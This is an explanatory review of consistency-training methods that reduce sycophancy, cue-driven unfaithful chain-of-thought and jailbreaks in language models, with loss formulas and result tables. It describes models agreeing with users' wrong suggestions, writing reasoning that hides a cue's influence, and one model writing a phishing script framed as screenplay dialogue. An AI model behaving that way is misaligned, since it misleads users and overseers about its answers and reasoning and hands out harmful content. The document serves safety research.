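# Consistency training against sycophancy, biased reasoning and jailbreaks, and its effect on general capability

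## How can irrelevant words in a prompt change a model's answer?

Consistency training is a family of methods for making a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, behave the same way whether or not a prompt contains text that should make no difference. This text, called a *cue*, pushes the model toward an answer without giving valid evidence for it. A cue can be a user's guess, a misleading worked example, or a fictional frame around a dangerous request. The *clean prompt* is the request without the cue, and the *wrapped prompt* is the same request with the cue added.

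*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, answers the same multiple-choice question about oil spills twice. On the clean prompt, the model reasoned that spills usually reduce the nutrients available to plants, which supported option A. The wrapped prompt added a cue favoring option B, as a remark like "I think the answer is B" would. The model then reasoned that oil can break down and leave plants with more nutrients, which supported B. Both prompts contained the same facts about oil and plants. The second argument is about as coherent as the first, and nothing in it shows that the cue mattered.

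### How a cue moves the answer

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so on a multiple-choice question researchers can read off how strongly it favours A, B, C or D. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, did this for 13 versions of small open models (7 to 8 billion parameters) from five lineages, with and without a one-line suggestion. They define two quantities:

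gap = log P(model's own answer) − log P(suggested answer)

push = gap on the clean prompt − gap on the wrapped prompt

The gap is the lead that the model's own answer has over the suggested one when the prompt contains no suggestion, measured as the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces that lead. The answer can flip to the suggested option only if the push is at least as large as the gap. Suppose a model gives C a probability of 70% and B, the suggested option, 10%. The gap is the natural logarithm of 7, about 1.9, so a push of 2.5 puts B ahead. If the model had started at 98% for C and 0.5% for B, the gap would be about 5.3, and the same push would leave the answer at C.

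The measured push from "I think the answer is X" varied by at most a factor of two or three between a model's loosely held and firmly held answers, while the gap grew several-fold. Whether an answer flipped therefore depended mostly on how firmly the model held it. After post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, models followed the wrong suggestion on 12–52% of the questions they had answered correctly without it. When the same sentence came as a reply, after the model had already answered, they gave in on 61–100%.

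Some of this effect has little to do with deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't indicate which option is right, yet it produced between half and all of the shift toward B that a professor's endorsement of B produced. Mentioning a letter in the prompt is enough to make that letter a more probable answer. The base models showed this effect before post-training, and they ranked sources in much the same order as the post-trained models did.

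These results come from a single answer token, with no reasoning beforehand, so they may not carry over to models that reason at length. But they make later improvements harder to interpret. A model that follows fewer wrong suggestions after training may be giving suggestions less weight, or it may have become less likely to change any of its answers, including wrong ones that a user could have corrected.

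### Sycophancy, biased reasoning and jailbreaks

Sycophancy is agreement with a user's stated view even when that view is wrong. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example. Google's Flan-PaLM models, apart from the smallest, rejected false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 close to 100% of the time. When the prompt introduced the user as a mathematics professor who agreed with the sum, the models tended to agree too, even though they could reject it without that cue.

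The problem persists in much stronger systems, though it now takes more conversation to bring out. For the benchmark *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user press eight recent models over ten-turn conversations. The models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, failed between 26% and 64% of the 390 sycophancy scenarios. A single unwarranted clause could count as a failure, and about a third of the failures were severe. Adding a system prompt (standing instructions from the operator) to put accuracy first cut GPT-6-Astra's failure rate from 27.4% to 3.1%. But it also made most of the models colder, which a sycophancy score alone would miss. On a separate set of 110 scenarios, Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate of failing to respond properly to what the user had shared about their feelings or situation rose from 5.5% to 41.8%.

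Biased reasoning is step-by-step reasoning that justifies the cued answer, usually without mentioning the cue. It appears in the model's *chain of thought*, the text in which the model works through a problem before giving a final answer. A chain of thought is *faithful* if it accurately describes how the model reached that answer. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a chain of thought can be unfaithful. They gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A, and on a new question the models produced arguments for A that left out the pattern.

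Chua and colleagues link faithfulness to consistency because a faithful explanation should let a reader predict what the model will do on related inputs. The oil-spill reasoning fails this test. A reader of the first answer would expect the model to keep saying that spills reduce nutrients, but the cue reversed that claim.

Newer reasoning models, which write long chains of thought by default, acknowledge hints more often, but the rate varies widely between models. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) added six kinds of hint to 498 questions and tested 12 open-weight models on them. Depending on the model, a hint switched the answer to the hinted option in an average of 20–45% of runs. In those runs, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 40–90% of the time, again depending on the model. Across all models, it acknowledged sycophancy hints, which cited a Stanford professor, 54% of the time.

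The 54% figure depends on how acknowledgment is measured. It comes from an AI judge that asked whether the reasoning actually depended on the hint. A second method, which accepted matching keywords as an acknowledgment and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of AI judges, gave 97% on sycophancy hints. A model can mention a cue without admitting its influence, so Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, looked for a stated decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference. All 15 of their models stated such a decision less often when the cue arrived in the output of a software tool than when identical text was in the user's message. Counting mentions is also, at best, an indirect measure of faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be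 faithful without naming the hint, and that a model may mention a hint in a final check even though the hint played no part in the reasoning.

A jailbreak is a prompt that reframes a harmful request so that a model complies instead of refusing. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for a phishing script. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, refuses the direct request. When the jailbreak asked for the same material as dialogue in a screenplay for a film festival, a version of the model that had already gone through an older form of consistency training wrote the scene.

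*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) treats sycophancy, which concerns facts, and jailbreaks, which concern harm, as the same problem. In both, the model behaves well on a clean prompt but badly when that prompt is wrapped in irrelevant words. Han and colleagues call both "failures of invariance", meaning that the output changes with something it should not depend on. Biased reasoning is also such a failure, but it shows in the model's argument as well as in its answer.

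The common description suggests a common remedy, since the model already behaves correctly on some prompts and only has to do so on more of them. This assumes that the model's behaviour on the clean prompt is good, since training would otherwise spread a bad habit, and that a clean prompt exists. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* that a model can pick up a user's preferences from hints scattered through the text, so there is no single sentence to delete. The order of answer options has no clean version either, because options always come in some order.

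### From labelled data to the model's own answers

The standard way to change a model's behaviour is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts, each with a target response, and adjust the model's parameters to make those responses more probable. The hard part is obtaining good targets.

Wei and colleagues built their training examples from 17 existing labelled datasets. For example, they turned a film review labelled "positive" into a true or false claim about the review's sentiment. They then added an invented user who agreed or disagreed with the claim at random, and set the target answer to match the label regardless of the user's opinion. They also removed every claim that the model judged wrongly when no opinion was present, reasoning that a model cannot learn to separate truth from opinion when it does not know the truth. After fine-tuning, the models repeated users' opinions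 4.7–10% less often on questions without a correct answer. The larger models also rejected false sums almost perfectly, but the smallest model agreed with all of them.

This worked as a first demonstration, but it needed correct labels, so it is limited to questions that someone has already answered. It also left out the questions that the model gets wrong, even though a cue can change a model's answers to those too.

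Consistency training avoids the labels by using consistency regularisation, an older machine-learning idea that a model should make the same prediction for an example and for an altered copy of it. In *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019) altered film reviews by translating them into another language and back, then penalised the model for any difference between its two predictions. With 20 labelled reviews, they reached an error rate of 4.2%, lower than the previous best model's, which had used 25,000. The technique began as a way to improve capability, in this case accuracy, and was later used for safety. Chua and colleagues applied the idea to cues by fine-tuning a model to respond to a prompt containing a cue as it had responded to the same prompt without one.

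### How researchers measure the failures

The main measure for sycophancy and biased reasoning is the *biased reasoning rate*, or BRR:

BRR = P(cued wrong answer | wrapped prompt) − P(same answer | clean prompt)

BRR subtracts the rate on clean prompts because a model sometimes picks the wrong option without any encouragement. For example, a hypothetical model that gives the cued wrong answer on 40% of wrapped prompts and 10% of clean ones has a BRR of 30 percentage points. If training lowers the wrapped figure to 16% and leaves the clean figure at 10%, the BRR falls to 6 points. The *BRR ratio* is the BRR after training divided by the BRR before, so lower is better. Here it is 6/30 = 0.2, which means training removed 80% of the effect.

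A model that gave the wrong answer on 40% of wrapped prompts and 34% of clean ones would also score 6 points, even though it had only become worse at the questions. The BRR therefore means little without the accuracy on clean prompts. Opposite changes can also cancel out in an average. Imran and colleagues note that if a cue moves a model toward the cued answer on half the questions and away from it on the other half, the difference between the two rates is zero, so they count switches question by question instead.

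The BRR also does not measure faithfulness directly. Chua and colleagues could treat it as a sign of unfaithful reasoning because they read 1,040 responses that went along with a cue and found that the models almost never mentioned the cue. For models that disclose the cue about half the time, the BRR shows how strongly the cue influences answers, but not whether the reasoning discloses that influence.

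Researchers usually measure jailbreaks by the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that obtain the harmful content. Some papers instead report the share that the model resists. A model could reach an attack success rate of zero by refusing everything, so researchers also measure *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests that look harmful. Test sets for over-refusal are built from these borderline requests, so the rates measured on them overstate how often ordinary users meet a refusal.

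### Where capability comes in

These methods all change parameters that the model also uses for mathematics, science and following instructions, so training against cues can affect unrelated abilities. Researchers check for this by running general tests before and after training. In one comparison by Han and colleagues, ordinary supervised fine-tuning on consistency data lowered a model's score by 28 points on MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems.

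Training meant to improve safety can lower general ability, leave it unchanged or raise it. A rise is called *capability spillover*. A higher score on wrapped prompts does not count as spillover, because a model that stops following wrong guesses will get more of those questions right, and that is the safety improvement. Spillover has to appear on clean prompts or unrelated tasks, and it has to be larger than the random variation between test runs. A flat score does not rule out spillover, since a test can only detect gains in the abilities it covers.

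Further fine-tuning of any kind can shift a model's scores, so even a real gain may not come from the cue. To isolate the cue's effect, researchers use a *self-training control*, in which a second copy of the model gets the same fine-tuning on its own answers but with no cue in the prompts. The difference between the two copies is the effect of the cue.

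## How does training a model on its own uncued answers reduce biased reasoning?

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the method that Chua and colleagues introduced, uses a model's behaviour on clean prompts as training data for wrapped ones. It has three steps:

1. Give the model a clean prompt and sample a response, including any step-by-step reasoning.
2. Add a cue that points to a randomly chosen answer option.
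3. Fine-tune the model to give the response from step 1 when it reads the wrapped prompt from step 2.

In one training question, Jane thinks today is 11 March 2002, but it is really 12 March, and the model has to work out the date a week ago. On the clean prompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo counted back seven days and chose D, 5 March. Chua and colleagues then added the remark "If you ask me, my answer would be E" to the prompt and kept the reasoning that ends in D as the training target. That reasoning does not mention the remark because the model wrote it without seeing the remark.

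### The loss, and why it needs no correct answers

Step 3 minimises the cross-entropy loss, summed over all the wrapped prompts:

loss(θ) = − Σ log P_θ(clean response | wrapped prompt)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and P_θ is the probability the model assigns to the whole response. It is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens (words or pieces of words), each given the tokens before it. The loss is low when the model, given the wrapped prompt, assigns a high probability to the clean response.

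Because each target is a random sample from the original model, the average loss for a prompt splits into two parts:

average loss = H(P₀(· | clean)) + KL(P₀(· | clean) ‖ P_θ(· | wrapped))

P₀ is the original model. H, the entropy, measures how much its responses to the clean prompt vary, which fine-tuning cannot change. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's responses to the wrapped prompt are from the original model's responses to the clean one. It is zero only when the two response distributions are identical, so the loss is lowest when the cue makes no difference.

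Suppose a model picks C on 70% of clean samples and each of the other three options on 10%. Adding a cue that favors B changes this to 55% for B, 30% for C and 7.5% for each of the other two. The divergence between the two distributions is then about 0.48, and training can bring it to zero only by restoring the original percentages when the cue is present, including the 10% for B.

The formula does not use the correct answer, so if the model gets a question wrong on the clean prompt, BCT trains it to give the same wrong answer when a cue is present. Such cases were common in Chua and colleagues' data. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 91% of the easier school science questions correctly, but only 59% of those from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Training on the wrong answers could still teach the model to disregard the cue, though it could not teach it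 anything about the subject. Wei and colleagues had to leave out questions that their model got wrong without a cue.

Chua and colleagues made the choice in step 2 random so that the cue would be uncorrelated with the right answer, not anti-correlated. If every training cue named a wrong option, the model could fit most of the data by avoiding whatever the user suggests, and the cue would still influence its answers.

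Suppose a model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly on clean prompts and spreads its errors evenly across the wrong options. If the cue always names a wrong option, the training target (the model's uncued answer) matches the cue on only about 7% of questions, so the rule "never pick the suggested option" fits the other 93%. If the cue names one of the four options at random, the target matches it 25% of the time, and the same rule produces a high loss on those examples.

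Later experiments differ in whether any cues name the correct answer. Irpan and colleagues trained against sycophancy with cues that always named an incorrect answer. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) used 1,213 cues, of which 239 named the correct answer. Including correct cues stops the model from learning to avoid suggested answers, but it does not teach the model to use good suggestions, because the training target is its response to the uncued prompt in either case.

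### The experiment on GPT-3.5-Turbo

Chua and colleagues got their results on GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model from 2023, so those results are outdated as a guide to current models. Later papers still use their data and much of their design.

The researchers built 10,000 training pairs from three collections of multiple-choice questions. Half of the responses contained step-by-step reasoning, and half gave only the answer. The cue was always a suggested answer, in 64 paraphrases written by GPT-4, and its place in the prompt varied. To preserve the model's ability to follow ordinary instructions, they added 10,000 general instruction examples, also with GPT-3.5-Turbo's own responses. They ran the fine-tuning eight times on the same data and averaged the results.

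The self-training control is a second copy of the model, trained on the same mixture of reasoned and answer-only responses, the same instruction data and the same number of tokens, but with no cue in its prompts. In principle it has nothing to learn, because the divergence in the formula above is zero from the start.

In practice, training on a limited sample of responses still changes the model's parameters. The loss also included the prompts, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service had no option at the time to exclude them, so both copies learned to predict the text of the questions too.

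For most of the tests, Chua and colleagues took 150 questions from each of four datasets not used in training, and the cue always pointed to a wrong answer. They tested the suggested answer, plus eight cues that were absent from the training data. The table shows the biased reasoning rate (BRR) for each cue in percentage points. For positional bias and "Are you sure?", which favour no particular option, it shows how often the model changed its answer.

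| Cue | What the model sees | Before training | After control | After BCT | BRR ratio for BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (trained) | The user favours an option | 23 | 16 | 3 | 0.14 |
| Wrong few-shot example | An example gives a wrong answer to the same question | 36 | 28 | 10 | 0.29 |
| "Are you sure?" | The user questions a correct first answer | 50 | 39 | 17 | 0.34 |
| Squares | A black square marks the right option in the examples, then a wrong one | 52 | 34 | 21 | 0.41 |
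| Distractor fact | A trivial fact about one option's first letter | 14 | 12 | 6 | 0.42 |
| Hindsight | Examples in which sound bets always pay off, then one that does not | 34 | 33 | 25 | 0.73 |
| Planted answer | A wrong answer that the model appears to have given already | 33 | 32 | 25 | 0.74 |
| Wrong argument | Someone else's reasoning for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 | 0.89 |
| Positional bias | The same two options in the opposite order | 51 | 48 | 49 | 0.95 |
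| Average of the eight untrained cues | | 43 | 38 | 27 | 0.63 |

The cue used in training lost almost all of its effect. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the suggested wrong answer on 35.5% of prompts with the cue before training and on 15.6% afterwards. The original model chose the same answer on 12.5% of prompts without the cue. Accuracy on prompts with the cue rose from 48.0% to 59.0%, close to the original model's 61.7% without it. Accuracy on prompts without the cue changed little.

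The control alone produced about a third of this reduction, removing 7 of the 20 points on the trained cue and 5 of the 16 points on the average of the untrained ones. Measured against the control, BCT lowered the average on untrained cues by 29% rather than 37%. That is still a substantial effect, and the difference from the control was statistically significant for every untrained cue except positional bias.

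Similarity to the trained cue does not explain which other cues had less effect after training. A planted answer resembles the trained cue, a suggested answer, because both name an option, yet its effect fell by only a quarter. The effect of the black squares fell by more than half, even though they don't indicate an answer by themselves and the model has to learn the pattern from the examples.

### Fewer persuasive wrong arguments

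Some biased reasoning is easy to spot because the argument contradicts the answer. Chua and colleagues call biased reasoning *coherent* when the argument is internally consistent and supports the cued answer, even if its premises are false. One economics question asked what would most likely produce stronger growth. The right answer was investment tax credits, but after a misleading example, GPT-3.5-Turbo argued for a falling stock of capital goods, reasoning that businesses might be investing in newer and more efficient technology.

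To find out whether BCT reduces this kind of reasoning too, the researchers collected 971 responses to MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. They rated the 439 that followed the cue for coherence from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written them. Biased responses rated 4 or 5 made up 27.2% of all responses from the original model, 21.9% from the control and 15.1% from the BCT model. Incoherent biased reasoning fell less, from 24.1% to 20.8%. Each figure has a margin of error of four to five points, so BCT's advantage over the original model is clearer than its advantage over the control.

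Coherent biased reasoning is a problem for any training that relies on human graders. A grader who does not know the answer and cannot check the premises can judge only the quality of the argument. The grader therefore approves persuasive arguments, and training on that approval makes similar ones more common. The researchers themselves could tell whether an argument about an MMLU question was coherent, but not whether its answer was correct. BCT avoids this problem because it trains the model on the reasoning it produced without the cue, so nobody has to find the flaw in the biased reasoning.

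### How much variety and data BCT needs

Much of the benefit on untrained cues depended on varying the wording of the suggested answer during training. When Chua and colleagues used a single wording, the average BRR ratio on those cues was 0.80 instead of 0.63.

Gupta and colleagues found something similar for the cue's place in the prompt. They trained two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer with a single letter, and placed every training cue before the question. BCT then did much less against cues that came after the answer options, and it made Llama follow cues at the very end of the prompt more often than before training. Training with cues in four places fixed this on both models, but on Llama it also halved the improvement for cues at the front.

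Step-by-step reasoning in the training data helped but was not essential. In another run, Chua and colleagues added cues only to examples with a bare answer, and used 17,000 examples instead of 10,000 to keep the amount of text the same. When they tested this model on prompts that asked for reasoning, the average ratio on untrained cues was 0.70. Most of the improvement therefore carried over from answers to reasoning, which suggests that cues affect both in similar ways.

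The hindsight cue was an exception. In that test, the model has to judge a bet by its expected value and disregard its outcome. Full BCT lowered the rate of cued answers from 47.6% to 38.2%, but the rate was 51.5% after training on bare answers.

The method also works when BCT examples are a small part of the training data. When 2,000 of 100,000 training examples (2%) were BCT examples, the average ratio was 0.66. Larger shares did not always help, possibly because the model overfitted to the one kind of cue in its training data. The number of BCT examples may matter more than their share. When Imran and colleagues tuned BCT for two newer models, they needed at least 2,000 examples to get a significant reduction.

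### Where the generalisation stops

The influence of wrong arguments fell only from 67 to 59 points. Chua and colleagues suggest that the other cues draw the model toward an option, whereas an argument also gives it flawed steps to copy. Learning to disregard suggestions might not prevent that copying.

Experiments by Imran and colleagues indicate that the obstacle is the choice of training cue, not BCT itself. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, on prompts that contained wrong arguments. Both models then followed such arguments significantly less often, even on the much harder questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

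Positional bias is a more basic limit. Two responses always appear in some order, so step 1 has no clean prompt to start from. To test for this bias, researchers asked the model which of two responses was better, then swapped their order. After BCT on prompts with suggested answers, the model changed its verdict about as often as after the control.

A further test asked whether BCT makes a model more consistent in general. GPT-4 rewrote each of 600 questions in ten ways, using slang, typing errors or irrelevant background, and the researchers checked that the right answer stayed the same. They measured how much the model's answers varied across the ten versions by their entropy:

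entropy = − Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the ten versions that received a given answer. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0 bits, and one that answers A seven times, B twice and C once scores 1.16. GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 after BCT, so its answers became slightly less consistent. The control also scored 1.10, which suggests that the fine-tuning caused the increase, not the cues. GPT-4 scored 0.76, so GPT-3.5-Turbo had room to improve.

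Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, define invariance in a way that makes this result easier to understand:

f(g(x)) = f(x) for all x

In this formula, x is a prompt, f is the model's behaviour and g is a change to the prompt that should not matter. A model can satisfy the equation for one g and fail it for another. BCT trains on one kind of change, adding a suggested answer. This also makes the model more consistent when several other cues point to an option, but not when the question is reworded. A low BRR is therefore evidence that the model resists particular cues, and a developer who wants consistency across paraphrases has to train and test for it separately.

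### Results on newer models

Results on newer models are less consistent. Gupta and colleagues found that BCT removed at least three quarters of the trained cue's effect on Gemma. On Llama, the share of correct answers that the cue could overturn fell by 20 percentage points, but five untrained cues kept almost exactly the same influence as before. Imran and colleagues found a significant average reduction in the effect of untrained cues on Llama, but not on GPT-OSS, which followed planted answers more often after BCT. Their reductions were smaller than those on GPT-3.5-Turbo, and they suspect this is because their test questions were much harder than their training questions.

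The control's contribution also varies. On Gemma, it achieved about two thirds of BCT's reduction on the trained cue, while on Llama it increased cue following. In Imran and colleagues' experiments, the controls stayed close to the original models on most untrained cues. The one-third share on GPT-3.5-Turbo therefore may not hold in other settings.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah et al., 2026) reports the weakest results. Across five open models, the average BRR ratio after BCT was 0.78 on its held-out set. Qwen3-4B improved most, to about 0.53, while Gemma-3-4B barely changed and Qwen3-8B got slightly worse.

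The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, may explain part of this. Gupta and colleagues tried a range of rates, and the best ones for BCT were 10 to 100 times higher than those in Gautam and colleagues' published configurations.

Which tokens the loss covers may also matter. Gupta and colleagues also trained Gemma with a version of BCT that computes the loss only on the response, as the formula at the start implies. This version resisted cues not used in training better than any other method they tried on Gemma. It also left out the instruction data and raised the learning rate another tenfold, so the experiment does not show which of the three changes was responsible.

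## Is it better to match the model's words or its internal activations?

BCT compares only the model's responses, so a cue could still disturb much of the computation as long as the final words come out the same. Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced in October 2025, instead trains the model so that its internal activations while processing a wrapped prompt resemble those while processing the clean one.

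### The residual stream

Models such as Gemma and Llama are stacks of layers. The model first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers (2,560 in Gemma 3 4B). Each layer takes this vector as input and adds something to it. Researchers call the running total the *residual stream* and its values at a given layer and token *activations*.

Each layer adds to the total in two ways. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. A remark like "I think the answer is B" can therefore affect the answer only if attention carries information from the remark into the vectors of later tokens.

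### Overwriting the activations by hand

Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tested whether restoring the clean activations would help Gemma 2 2B. They used *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They recorded the model's activations on a clean MMLU question. Then they ran it on the wrapped version, in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and overwrote the activations with the recorded ones, except in the response.

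Without patching, the model avoided the suggested answer on 49% of questions. Patching only layer 20 raised this to 65%, and patching every layer raised it to 86%. Irpan and colleagues argue that patching more layers works better because it leaves the cue fewer ways to influence the answer.

The 86% is probably close to the maximum. Even a model that ignored the suggestion would sometimes choose the same wrong option by mistake. If the suggested answer is picked at random from the three wrong options, this happens on a third of the questions the model gets wrong. Gemma 2 2B answers 61% of MMLU questions correctly without a cue, so its maximum is about 100 − 39/3 = 87%.

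Irpan and colleagues describe the test inconsistently, which makes it harder to interpret. In the text, they patch every token of the prompt, but in a figure caption they patch only the ending tokens that both prompts share. If they patch only the shared ending, the cue's own activations stay in place and can still affect the response. They name this as one possible source of the remaining 14%.

Patching can't be used as a defence because it needs the clean prompt every time the model runs, and a deployed model receives only the wrapped prompt. ACT is meant to train the same effect into the model's parameters.

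### The ACT loss

For each pair of prompts, ACT minimises

loss(θ) = average over l and t of ‖ h_θ(wrapped) − sg[h_θ₀(clean)] ‖²

Here h is the activation vector at layer l and token t, θ stands for the parameters during training, and θ₀ for the parameters before training. The squared double bars denote squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between the two vectors' entries. If a clean activation were (3, 1) and the wrapped one (5, 2), that token and layer would contribute 2² + 1² = 5. The loss averages these contributions over all layers and all matching tokens.

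The *stop-gradient*, sg, makes the optimiser treat the clean activation as a constant. Training can then reduce the distance only by moving the wrapped activation toward the clean one. If both could move, the model might also learn to process clean prompts as if they contained a cue.

Irpan and colleagues multiply the loss by 0.0001 because even small gradients from activations can change a model's behaviour a lot. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) uses the same factor to prevent numerical overflow, since activations can reach magnitudes of 100 to 300 or more.

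The ACT formula doesn't include a response, so the model only has to process the two prompts, whereas BCT requires it to generate an answer to every clean prompt. Any improvement in the answers under ACT comes indirectly from changing how the model processes prompts.

### Why the position of the cue matters

Training became unstable when Irpan and colleagues matched activations at every token, so they restricted the loss to the longest ending shared by the clean and wrapped prompts. If the wrapped prompt opens with "I like answer A" and then asks the question, the shared ending covers the whole question. Every token in it comes after the cue and has an exact counterpart in the clean prompt.

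When the cue comes at the end of the prompt, ACT has far fewer activations to match, because the shared ending is only the few tokens that close the prompt. Adding the question's tokens to the loss would not help. They come before the cue and can't attend to it, so their activations are already the same in both prompts. Irpan and colleagues note that this weakens ACT against jailbreaks that add text at the end, though it still had some effect on them.

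ACT has the same weakness with suggested answers. When Gupta and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with every cue before the question, ACT reduced the following of wrong cues in that position by more than 90% in both models, but by less than 10% when the cues came at the end of the prompt.

The shared-ending rule cannot fully explain this, because BCT has no such rule and was also weak on cues at the end until its training cues varied in position. Varying the position should help ACT less, because when a training cue comes last, ACT has only a few tokens to learn from.

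### Sycophancy results on five models

Irpan and colleagues compared ACT with BCT and *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model to make a preferred response more likely relative to a rejected one. They used the model's answer to the clean prompt as the preferred response and its answer to the wrapped prompt as the rejected one. DPO thus has the same target as BCT, but also trains the model away from its current answer to the wrapped prompt.

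The training questions came from three collections of science and reasoning problems, and the test questions came from MMLU. In both sets, the user suggested a wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of test questions on which each model avoided the suggested answer. The last column shows the ceiling, calculated as above from each model's accuracy without a cue.

| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT | DPO | Estimated ceiling |
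|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 72.0 | 87 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 71.9 | 92 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 66.1 | 89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 72.5 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 73.0 | 97 |

On the four Gemma models, BCT and ACT both closed between a third and just over half of the gap to the ceiling. ACT did slightly better on the two Gemma 2 models, and the two methods were about equal on Gemma 3. Each figure has a margin of error of roughly one point, which covers the choice of test questions but not the variation between training runs. Differences of two points are therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

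Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only frontier model in the comparison, had little room to improve. Before training, it avoided the suggested answer on 86.0% of questions, about 11 points below its estimated ceiling, while Gemma 2 2B started 38 points below its own. BCT raised Gemini's score by 3.2 points. ACT raised it by 0.7, which is within the margin of error. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well either method would work on a strong model that was still sycophantic. Irpan and colleagues also ran Gemini with its thinking mode off, so the result may not carry over to models that reason before answering.

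DPO was the best method on the smallest model and the worst on Gemini, where it lowered the score by 13 points. This may be because Gemini usually resisted the suggestion before training. When it did, the "rejected" response was as good as the preferred one, but DPO would still train the model away from it.

ACT also gained much less than patching on Gemma 2 2B, 15 points compared with 37. Patching supplies the exact clean activations for every question, whereas a trained model has to approximate them on questions it has never seen. When Irpan and colleagues updated only the second half of the layers, the score dropped from 64.0% to 60.0%, so part of the useful change happens in the earlier layers.

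### Matching attention or MLP activations instead

The residual stream is a sum of contributions from attention and MLPs, so a developer could also match either contribution. Gautam and colleagues tried both in June 2026. They trained only small matrices added to the attention part of each layer and left the MLPs unchanged.

*Attention consistency training* (AttCT) matches where the model looks. Each layer has several attention heads, and for every token, each head spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and the ones before it. A cue can draw some of this weight away from the question. AttCT compares the weights on the two prompts using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

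loss = average over layers, heads and tokens of JSD(A_clean, A_wrapped)

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

A_clean and A_wrapped are one head's weights for the same token in the two prompts, and KL is the divergence from the BCT formula. If a head splits its weight 70/30 between two tokens on the clean prompt and 30/70 on the wrapped one, the JSD is about 0.08. The JSD never exceeds 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, whereas the ordinary KL divergence can be infinite when the head gives a token zero weight on one prompt. Of seven losses compared, the JSD loss trained most smoothly.

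*MLP consistency training* (MLPCT) matches what the MLPs compute. Inside each MLP is a longer vector whose entries act roughly like detectors for features of the text. MLPCT compares these vectors by their direction:

loss = average over layers and tokens of (1 − cos(m_wrapped, m_clean))

Here m is the MLP's internal vector, and cos is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Since the MLPs' weights are fixed, training can lower this loss only by changing what attention passes to them.

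Gautam and colleagues trained five open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters on 4,000 sycophancy prompts. The table gives the average BRR ratio on two sets of questions with suggested answers. The last column shows how often the model sided with the user on a separate set of 999 questions, many about political and philosophical opinions. A score of 50% would mean no sycophancy.

| Method | What it matches | BRR ratio, held-out set | BRR ratio, MMLU | Agreement on opinion questions |
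|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 90% |
| BCT | Output words | 0.78 | 0.95 | 78% |
| ACT | Residual stream | 0.04 | 0.03 | 80% |
| AttCT | Attention weights | 0.02 | 0.09 | 84% |
| MLPCT | MLP activations | 0.19 | 0.10 | 84% |

The three internal methods almost eliminated the effect of suggested answers, but they made little difference on the opinion questions. They seem to have taught the models to disregard one kind of remark in multiple-choice questions, which is much narrower than reducing sycophancy in general. BCT's 78% in the last column is low because of one model, Gemma-3-27B, whose agreement fell from 92% to 46%. The other four models stayed between 83% and 93%.

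The BCT figures conflict with Irpan and colleagues' results, in which BCT and ACT did about equally well. Gautam and colleagues used low learning rates for BCT, which probably explains much of the difference.

When Gupta and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method, neither matching words nor matching activations was consistently better. On Gemma-2-2B, BCT removed about three quarters of the effect of the cue used in training, while ACT and AttCT removed about half. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of correct answers that the cue could overturn fell by 32 percentage points with ACT, 28 with AttCT and 20 with BCT, though the difference between AttCT and BCT could be due to chance.

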